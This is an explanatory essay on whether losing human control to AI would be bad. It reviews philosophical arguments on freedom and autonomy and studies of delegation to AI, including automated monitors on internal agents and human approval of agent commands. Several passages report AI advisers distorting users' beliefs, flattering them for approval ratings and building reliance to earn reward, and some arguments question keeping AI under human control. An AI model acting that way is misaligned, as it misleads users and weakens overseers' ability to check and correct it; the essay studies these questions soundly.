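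In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett addresses utilitarians, who judge a future by the total wellbeing in it or by how far it satisfies the preferences of the beings it contains. Many of them expect unaligned AI to produce almost nothing of value. Barnett thinks they are probably picturing a "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, whereas real systems might be quite different.

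A sceptic could say that AI systems are perhaps 70% likely to be conscious, whereas people certainly are. Barnett replies that AI systems might also be more conscious than people, or keener to promote wellbeing. There could also be enough of them to outweigh the doubt. If the energy that supports one person could run ten AI minds that would be equally happy if conscious, a 70% chance that they are conscious would give an expected seven happy minds in place of one.

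He tentatively concludes that alignment work may be neither good nor bad if only total wellbeing counts. He thinks its benefits are much clearer for anyone who wants the human species to survive or people alive today to do well, so his argument applies only under the impartial standard.

A comment on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes its argument about preferences. The commenter doesn't expect economic production to be the main reason future beings exist, so the preferences of AIs that do economic work would be a poor guide to how good the future is. But the commenter admits having no clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

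In 2018, Christiano asked when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, "by its own and even by our lights", as *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* puts it. He described, but didn't share, a common intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they chose to do. By "unaligned" he meant only that an AI isn't trying to do what its operators want. Grown-up daughters aren't trying to do what their parents want either, and many of them turn out well. An unaligned AI could likewise be good, both impartially and by human values. Some readers objected that an AI we would willingly leave the universe to is aligned in every way that matters. Whatever people call such an AI, they would have to know in advance whether they had built one.

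Competition might also remove whatever made the AI systems' lives worth having. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi imagines digital minds that people or other machines can copy and modify. The ones that worked best would multiply, and traits that served no purpose could disappear, as whales' feet did. In an extreme case that he takes from Bostrom, digital minds could lose conscious experience because it didn't help them compete. On most impartial views, a galaxy full of such minds would be worth nothing, however active they were.

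Duvenaud's answer to these arguments is that people should keep control first and decide afterwards. If they stayed in charge and concluded that an AI civilisation would be wonderful, they could still create one, whereas losing control first might leave them with "locust-like beings" that wanted growth for its own sake. Wiblin objected that something might be objectively valuable without any person endorsing it, so machines could achieve it after people had lost power. Duvenaud agreed this was possible but considered it a very odd corner case, since a world in which people had died out would probably have gone wrong in other ways too.

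Human control of AI is safer for people than for the AI systems. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if we create AI systems whose interests matter, it will be extremely hard to both protect ourselves from them and avoid mistreating them. For instance, operators who could rewrite a system whenever it wanted something inconvenient would be well protected, but the system would have no protection from them. People who profited from such systems would also be poor judges of whether to free them. Someone who cares about impartial value therefore has reason to worry about permanent human control as well as about losing control.

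### Control that people never had

Edward Lee, an engineer who has designed software for 40 years, argues in his essay *Are We Losing Control?* that "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He thinks it is absurd to imagine 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything, and that individual designers don't control much either. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany, which builders copied from older boats. Bad boats sank before anyone could copy them, so the sea shaped the fleet's design. Similarly, Lee suggests that teenagers may have done more than engineers to shape Facebook.

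In the abstract of a later chapter, *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) adds that outcomes could be bad even if every deliberate design decision were ethical. But he doesn't recommend giving up. He thinks people can nudge technology with incentives, penalties and education, and that gentle nudges can redirect even something large and hard to turn.

Agriculture is the largest example. According to Assadi, farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than the people they replaced, and no one chose this path for humanity. Ben Garfinkel makes the same point about the modern world in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, and concludes that it is unclear what "losing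 control of our future" means.

Hanson thinks our descendants were "never going to be aligned" with us, even without AI. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which would soon produce people whose values seemed alien to us. He also thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, so if those changes were good overall, we have benefited partly from people's failure to foresee them.

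These arguments show that there may be less to lose than the arguments from inferiority and speed suggest, but they don't show that a future beyond human control would be good by any of the three standards. Garfinkel himself separates whether people will have less freedom to choose the outcome from whether the outcome will be worse. He thinks it could be much worse, because human biology pushes people towards certain values and AI might have very different ones.

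People also control a good deal at smaller scales. Garfinkel mentions *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have almost as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had 20,000 years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. The essay *On the emergence of history's reins* likewise says that people are good at steering small and medium-sized things, such as vaccination campaigns, and bad at steering international politics over 50 years. It treats this as a difference of degree, since people deliberately abolished slavery and created the United Nations, even though they didn't foresee all the effects.

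Assadi also gives examples of people resisting competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules could make those countries more competitive. Some constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries even though they give no obvious competitive advantage.

Even if humanity has never controlled its future, it might have been about to start. Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding everything: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or defences so good that each community could safely ignore its rivals. If the first has a 50% chance of happening, and each of the others has a 50% chance if those before it don't happen, there is at least a one-in-eight chance that humanity won't choose its future. But there could be a good chance that it will,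 perhaps with the help of AI that keeps its goals stable and enforces agreements. *On the emergence of history's reins* suggests that once somebody could steer humanity's future, the change would probably be permanent.

A bad transition to AI could therefore deprive people of control they don't yet have. Garfinkel adds that missing the chance to gain this control would be bad only if the people who gained it would have chosen a better future than the one that happens without it.

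### Whether anyone needs to steer

AI Impacts questions whether a civilisation's survival depends on deliberate steering, and history gives some support to that doubt. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time nobody could have steered humanity. Most people contributed to its survival by finding food and raising children.

For most of that time, though, nobody could have destroyed humanity either. A band of hunter-gatherers that made a terrible decision might have starved, but the band in the next valley would have been fine. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses make mistakes harder to contain, and the years since 1945 are too few to show how well civilisation copes with them when nobody is steering it. Governments have also tried to limit such dangers by signing treaties, setting up hotlines and, in 1987, agreeing to phase out the chemicals that were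 destroying the ozone layer. It is hard to say how much of our survival is due to these efforts and how much to luck.

Humanity's long record of surviving without steering its course also comes from a world that needed people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that protection. Farming made many lives worse, but a form of farming that killed all the farmers couldn't have lasted. If machines did the work and the fighting, a society could gradually lose all its people and still outcompete its neighbours. Lee's argument gives no reason to think people would survive that, but Davidson's does, because aligned AI would have a reason to keep people alive even if nobody needed them.

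## The case that losing control would be bad even under a benevolent AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has welcomed the idea of being "the family pet", as Luck reports in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024). The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this would be terrible however well the AI treated us, because we would not be free. If he is right, losing control would be bad even if every AI system were aligned, and the arguments from inferiority and speed might reach their last step without assuming that alignment fails.

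### The kind master

Sparrow relies on a theory of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit developed from an old republican tradition. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) explains it with the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. If freedom only means being able to "act unobstructed by others", as in Isaiah Berlin's account of "negative" liberty, this slave is free. Pettit thinks he isn't, because his master could start giving orders tomorrow and nobody would stop him.

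For Pettit, freedom is the absence of domination. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in some of her choices, at will and with impunity, even if he never does.

A power can affect people without anyone using it. The slave will probably try to guess what his master wants and do it. Hamilton also mentions a spouse who flatters a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst, and a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted adverts won't spoil the surprise. But Pettit's slave would be unfree even if he never thought about his master. Sparrow needs this stronger claim, since people might feel relaxed around a friendly AI.

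Interference can also happen without domination. An alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the drinks. A tax office takes people's money, but it doesn't dominate them if they can challenge its demands in court and vote for lower taxes. Pettit calls this ability to push back "antipower".

### Sparrow's argument

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in two parts. Joined together, and in slightly different words, they go like this:

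1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free, people must not have anything dominating them.
3. Something dominates people if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whether or not it ever does.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. So people would be unfree however well it treated them, and they should not want it to exist.

Step 4 uses "arbitrary" in Pettit's sense, in which interference is arbitrary if the person affected doesn't control it. A friendly AI would presumably have a good reason for everything it did, but its interference could still be arbitrary. Sparrow says that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator. A father who hides a boyfriend's letters from his adult daughter may be right that the boyfriend is unsuitable, but he is acting on his own view of her interests instead of hers.

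The AI could ask people what they wanted before acting. Sparrow replies that governments should listen to their citizens too, but that citizens' freedom ultimately depends on their ability to overthrow a government that doesn't listen. He doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence.

Engineers might instead try to build an AI that could never want to act against people. Sparrow doubts that they could, and also doubts that a machine with such limits would count as an agent. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

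Sparrow also borrows Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. A waiter and a millionaire can do this if the millionaire has no special power over the waiter. Sparrow thinks nobody could do it with a superintelligence.

The argument works best for a single, very powerful AI with a will of its own. Hamilton discusses a paper by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no will and so can't dominate anyone. They think algorithms might make people freer by replacing officials, whose decisions can depend on whether they are hungry or in a bad mood. But Sparks and Jayaram add that people must be able to challenge an algorithm's results, or it may just transmit the will of whoever made it.

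Sparrow's argument also barely applies to a world in which events move too fast for anyone to control. People can lose control of their future without having a master, as a village in the path of an avalanche does.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck, also a philosopher, tests the argument by putting God in the AI's place. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's description of God as able to do anything, all-knowing and free of irrational influences. Such a God would know which action was best and would always do it. The comparison only requires God to be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI, and it works even if God never intervenes in the world.

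Sparrow's reasons for calling the AI a master seem to apply to God as well. God would act on God's own view of what was good for people. Even if God consulted them first, they couldn't remove God from power, and they could hardly face God as equals. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should want God not to exist.

This is awkward for people who would like there to be a God, even if they don't believe in one. But someone who dislikes the idea of an all-powerful ruler can accept it, so the comparison alone doesn't refute Sparrow. Luck points out that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a state without domination, though he may have meant this figuratively.

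Luck avoids this conclusion by rejecting step 1. He imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humanity transform itself, and people become so decadent that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the AI can't act against people's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. People are less free in the second, but Luck thinks it is clearly better.

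Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which means as much freedom as they can have while something could still overrule them for the right reasons. His example is parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it entirely would also remove much of the care and intimacy that children need. Luck accepts that adults aren't vulnerable in the same way, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

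The alien example shows that other things can matter more than freedom, but not that losing freedom isn't bad. A man who lets a surgeon amputate his leg to stop an infection may have made the right choice, but he has still lost a leg. Luck therefore has a good reply to the claim that people should value freedom above everything else, which Sparrow needs to conclude that they shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence at all. But this reply doesn't refute the more modest claim that they would lose something valuable.

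Saving the aliens in the example would also take much less power than a superintelligence would have. A guard that could only prevent interstellar wars would have been enough, and it would have had no power over whom anyone married.

Luck compares a friendly AI to God, but God is good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. He claims only that if it were the right kind, the loss of freedom wouldn't make its existence bad.

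In a short reply, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call his approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. People who didn't understand the AI would have to take its word for it if, for example, it cancelled a space mission and explained that the mission would have led to a genocide in 400 years.

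### Constitutions, exits and off switches

Step 4 might be false if people gave the AI a constitution, kept a right to leave, or could take control back. Luck quotes a useful test from the scholars Arnold and Harris, who hold that power over a person is arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules or procedures reliably let her control how the powerful party uses it.

A constitution restrains a president because judges can rule against her and soldiers can refuse her orders. If an AI ran the courts and the army, it would obey the constitution only as long as it chose to, and people would still depend on its goodwill. Several AI systems could enforce the constitution against one another, as branches of government do. This would give people some protection if one system ignored the constitution, but none if all of them agreed to ignore it.

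A right to leave works well against powers weaker than a superintelligence. An employee with three other job offers doesn't have to put up with a bullying boss, and someone who could easily switch AI systems would be in a similar position. But to escape a superintelligence, people would need a place it couldn't reach. If it allowed them to live without AI in a remote valley, they would still depend on its permission.

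A *power to take control back* would come closest to removing the domination, because it would give people the same check on the AI that Sparrow says citizens have on a government. But people would have to be able to use it. An off switch that also cut off the food supply would make them about as free as a slave who may leave if he is willing to starve. Who holds the switch also matters, because if ten officials held it, the AI might not dominate them, but they could use it to dominate everyone else.

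Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so these protections don't have to be perfect to be worth having. If removing the AI took five years and a tenth of the world's income, people would be less free than if they could do it by referendum in a month, but freer than if they couldn't do it at all.

Sparrow's argument is therefore an objection to any AI that people can't remove, friendly or not. If people kept a real power to remove a friendly AI, they could accept most of his theory of freedom and still want the AI. He would probably reply that people couldn't remove a superintelligence.

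### Running one's own life

People can also value control because they want to run their own lives. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of her life from her own motives, without external control.

A person can lose autonomy without being dominated by anyone. Krook gives the example of addicts, whose lives are controlled by forces inside them. A woman might also ask a chatbot what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, and always do what it suggests. It wouldn't dominate her, since she could ignore it whenever she liked, but she would no longer really be running her own life.

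Krook thinks an AI that acted in people's best interests could do this to everyone. As in the argument from inferiority, people would follow its advice because they did worse without it, and they would gradually lose the skill to decide for themselves.

Self-driving cars show how people could begin to lose control to a benevolent AI. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. A passenger who gives up the steering wheel for that safety loses little autonomy, because she still chooses where to go. But in Krook's example, the car refuses to take her to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night because the roads are dangerous. The car is now making a decision about her life as well as about driving.

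Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of someone it considers unable to manage their own affairs. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years in one, until 2021, and told the judge she wanted her life back. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, although she was well enough to perform on world tours.

Her case shows how much people can hate losing their autonomy. But there were allegations of mistreatment too, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from losing autonomy alone. And a court imposed the conservatorship on her, whereas the people in Krook's scenario mostly hand over their decisions willingly.

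Krook assumes that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. He points out that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. But Douglass was denying that the slaves were happy, so his reply doesn't settle whether losing autonomy would be bad for someone who really was happy without it.

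People also accept smaller losses of autonomy in return for other things, as when soldiers enlist or monks take vows of obedience. Krook's assumption is more plausible for a total and permanent loss.

### What humanity could have become

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity could lose its potential, and so suffer an existential catastrophe, while people were still alive and comfortable. They might be stuck forever in a world much worse than the one they could have built, and they might not want to leave it.

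An AI could give ten billion people long and pleasant lives but permanently forbid new science and travel beyond the Earth. People would keep a good deal of personal autonomy, since they would choose their own friends, hobbies and meals, but humanity would still lose most of what it might have achieved.

A benevolent AI might help humanity achieve far more than it could alone. Whether handing over control to it would destroy humanity's potential depends partly on what "potential" means. The AI might be more likely than people to bring about the best possible future, if that is what the word means. But if it means the best future that people could choose and build for themselves, they would lose some of it as soon as the AI made the choice for them.

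### When control is wrong

Sparrow, Krook and Ord give reasons to want people to have control. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) argues that the value of control depends on who controls whom. Self-control is usually good, and perhaps good in itself. Many philosophers have considered it a virtue, and people admire the gymnast Simone Biles partly for her control over her body. Controlling another adult is usually bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case.

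Control over AI could resemble either of these. Nyholm thinks that if a hospital uses AI to pursue its own goals, the AI may be an extension of the hospital's agency, so controlling it is a kind of self-control. Losing control of it would then be a failure of self-control, like getting drunk and losing control of a car.

But if an AI system were a person, having complete control over it would be like owning a slave. People would then face a dilemma much like the one Bradley and Saad describe, between protecting themselves and treating AI systems well.

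Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons in the full moral sense, and he is more concerned about robots that represent people. When Elon Musk announced a humanoid robot in 2021, he said it would be weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. Nyholm thinks that completely controlling a much more lifelike robot could symbolise the control of one person by another, even if the robot had no mind. He recommends not making robots humanlike without a strong reason.

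According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want considerable but limited control over AI. Limited control is common between people and often harmless. For example, a head teacher can tell a teacher which subjects to teach, but not which religion to follow. Control over an AI system could have similar limits, so that people could stop it from hurting anyone but couldn't do whatever they liked with it.

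This would ease the dilemma but wouldn't remove it if AI systems were persons. The teacher gets paid, can complain to a union and can resign. A person who could be shut down at any moment would be in a much worse position, even with a very considerate employer.

Keeping an off switch is a problematic answer to Sparrow because, by Pettit's definition, a power to shut down AI systems at will would protect people from domination by making them the systems' masters. If the systems were persons, people's freedom would depend on denying the systems theirs. Rules about when people could use the switch would help, but might stop them from using it when they most needed to.

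### How bad a loss of freedom would be

Something is *bad in itself* if it makes an outcome worse even when it has no further bad effects. It doesn't have to make the outcome much worse. Hamilton thinks advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users. If he is right, domination can be real and objectionable without being close to a catastrophe.

A larger loss of freedom could still be worth accepting. In the earlier example with invented numbers, muddling through was worth 60 and a future run by aligned AI was worth 90, before subtracting anything for lost freedom. If the lost freedom subtracts 10, the future under AI is worth 80, so people give up something real but are still better off. If it subtracts 50, handing over control is a mistake, but the remaining 40 is still a lot of good. The loss would have to take away nearly all of the 90, and be permanent, to be an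 existential catastrophe.

Sparrow thinks people couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, which is a reason to expect the loss of control to be permanent, although a friendly one might choose to give up its power. To show that this would be a catastrophe, he would also have to argue that comfortable but unfree lives are worth very little. History gives some reason to doubt this. Most people have probably lived under domination of some kind, as slaves, serfs, subjects of kings or wives with few legal rights. This was a great evil, but many of them still had lives worth living.

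Krook assumes that nothing could compensate for the loss of autonomy, which would make the loss very severe. But to call it an existential risk, as he does, he would also have to show that it was permanent. Britney Spears got out of her conservatorship, but she had a court to appeal to. Humanity would have no outside judge, and people might have forgotten how to make important decisions. But they could perhaps learn again, and a benevolent AI would have a reason to teach them if they asked.

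Luck could conclude that losing control would be a catastrophe only by adding that the AI was the wrong kind of dominator, for example because it misjudged what was right and nobody could correct it. Nyholm and Vacek mainly discuss when control is morally acceptable, so to reach the same conclusion they would need a separate account of what happened after people lost it.

Ord is concerned with a drastic and lasting loss. For that concern to apply to a benevolent AI, he would have to show either that the AI would waste humanity's potential instead of fulfilling it, or that a future people didn't choose could never be worth nearly as much as one they chose.

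## Do people keep real authority over what they delegate?

Someone who delegates a decision keeps real authority over it if she can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Formal authority is easy to observe, because a company's rules or an app's settings show who may overrule the AI. Real authority is harder to observe, because a manager who approves everything might be checking carefully and finding nothing wrong, or might not be checking at all.

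Most of the evidence comes from chatbots and programming, where people already delegate a lot to AI. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, the AI model many of the studies are about.

### Taking a chatbot's advice

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

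On one account, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The account's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into caring less about it than she really does. It might also draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

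By this definition, neither deferring to an AI nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS is no less able to go where he wants.

The researchers could rarely tell from transcripts what people value, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which Claude rated from none to severe in each relevant conversation. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, such as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

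Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken an action that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may not come back to say so.

These figures are good evidence that severe cases are a small share of what people do with Claude, but weaker evidence about whether people keep real authority over what they delegate. The researchers screened out purely technical conversations, so they would have missed an accountant who could no longer check the spreadsheets Claude made for her. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see anyone's reliance grow over time.

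Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

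This weakens the argument that competition will keep AI trustworthy, as it does with carmakers, because a chatbot may gain customers by wrongly telling people they are right. The researchers also suggest a more innocent explanation, that people may simply like to defer.

Companies can use ratings like these to train their models, so users' approval could make the problem worse. The evidence is weak so far. The researchers used 360 invented prompts to test a model of human preferences of the kind companies use in training. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often answers were disempowering. In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people were leaving ratings.

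### How an adviser's influence could grow

Oberman's theoretical paper *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that when an AI only gives advice, any single piece of advice is safe because people can ignore it, but a long relationship with the AI may not be safe. In the paper's example, a driver asks an AI for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't find the way by herself. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the AI.

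In his model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next like this:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η measures how much the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ measures how fast reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth of influence as less of the person's behaviour remains to be influenced.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that η is 0.1, δ is 0.02, and the driver starts by ignoring all the advice. She follows it 10% of the time after one round and 60% after ten, and would eventually level off at 83%. If the adviser stopped encouraging reliance after round ten, its influence would take another 34 rounds to fall by half.

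Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Suppose the driver would always choose the right road on her own, and a hostile adviser could always make her take the wrong one. At an ε of 60%, she can then guarantee the right road only 40% of the time. An honest adviser might still get her there every time, but her power has fallen, much as Pettit's slave is unfree even under a kind master.

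An AI adviser that earns a reward whenever the user approves of its answer may have an incentive to make the user rely on it. Building reliance means giving up some reward now for more later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy is to build reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A company that tested such a system only in short sessions would see no sign of the problem.

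A fixed cap on ε would limit how much of her guarantee the driver could lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its incentive to build reliance. Neither would undo what had already happened. If a chatbot had talked someone into leaving his job, for example, wiping its memory wouldn't get him his job back.

The model shows how people could gradually lose authority, but not that they do. It leaves out people who use advice to make their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from an odd recommendation that there is a traffic jam ahead and picks a third road. She gains from the advice without giving up her judgment. The model also assumes that people's ability to manage alone stays constant, although it might decline with disuse, which would make their position worse. To apply the model to real people, we would need to know whether they stop second-guessing AI as they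 get used to it.

### Approving what agents do

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Claude. According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

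One explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something looks wrong, as a good manager might. But new users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also be giving Claude harder tasks that go wrong more often. And people who didn't trust Claude may have quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

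*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic post reprinted by the Greek Courier, also cautions that part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default.

Latent Space reports that about 73% of actions by the agents in the study appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring, because people can miss a mistake at first and still undo it later. But they do have to notice it eventually, and a single irreversible action can matter more than many reversible ones.

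A person can be involved in an AI's decisions without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That rate could mean that users approve requests without checking them, or that they check carefully and find few to refuse. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve more than 97%.

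To find out whether people were looking at the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling the testers its purpose. Once in each session, the vendor replaced an ordinary request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the most direct evidence here that people can keep formal authority while losing real authority. The command was on the screen and every tester had the right to refuse it, but most approved it. They also seem to have become less careful as they went on, as Oberman's model would predict, although boredom could have the same effect. Some of the decline may also come from differences between testers, since someone who approves everything without reading it will reach the fiftieth request sooner.

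The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment where a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But its data on real users suggest that many don't want to review each command either. By June 2026, 62% had turned off the requests at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command.

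People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. We would expect this if people were delegating operational decisions and keeping the strategic ones. But we don't know why they rejected the plans. A user who rejects a plan because she wants a blue button instead of a green one is exercising control over her project, but she might still miss a serious security flaw in the plan.

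### Reviewing twice as much code

Reviewers at software companies leave a record of what they look at, so researchers can follow their work over years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) from January 2024 to April 2026.

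The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By their cautious estimate, AI alone multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.46. The tools weren't assigned at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

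The total number of changes grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Human reviewers checked 68% of changes, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers checked 84%, up from about 19%.

For every 100 changes the company used to handle, these percentages give roughly the following numbers:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
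|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People were commenting on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold.

He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. The share of pull requests that the company accepted, or merged, fell from 91% to 85%, but the share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature.

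These rates are a much weaker measure of how well people were reviewing. A merge rate can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers approve whatever they get. Reversals are more informative, since they happen after the code is in use, but somebody has to notice the fault first. Suppose 1,000 changes contained ten serious faults, and people found and reversed eight. If the next 1,000 contained 16 and people found only half, there would still be eight reversals. Some faults also take years to show up, such as a security hole that no attacker has found yet.

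When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken the task seriously. These changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company's problem was mainly a shortage of reviewers for the amount of code, rather than general indifference among them.

If AI writes excellent code for a company, that doesn't show that people there are in control of it. The company could have better software than ever and nobody who knows how it works. Some research suggests that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of their code, but in a controlled experiment, later developers found code written with AI no harder to maintain.

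### Supervising AI research

AI companies now delegate part of their own research to AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. One level down, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was at the top level, where AI works without human involvement.

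Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. If both models tended to overstate Claude's role, the second would not correct the first. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise since February. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. They could then rate a sample of the tasks themselves.

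A human supervises all of the work that Claude leads, but real authority depends most on whether that human would notice if Claude reached a wrong conclusion. The index doesn't measure this, and more accurate ratings wouldn't change that.

The scale of delegated work gives some reason to doubt that people keep real authority over it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. People see more than these 50, because researchers also look at their own agents' results. But for most of what the agents do, people depend on automated systems to select what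 they should look at.

Human managers can also oversee only so many workers effectively, a limit that organisational researchers call the span of control. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, say that it is crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue. The number should be higher for tasks whose results are easy to verify. A person can accept a mathematical proof from an AI she doesn't trust if a program can check every step. They give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, for which people need either a very trustworthy AI or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

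In June 2026 Anthropic said that human review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, slow down, or review less, and competition makes the last option tempting.

### Working without the system

People can take back a decision they have delegated to AI only if someone is still able to make it. Several recent studies suggest that using AI can leave people less able to work without it, though the effect depends on how they use it.

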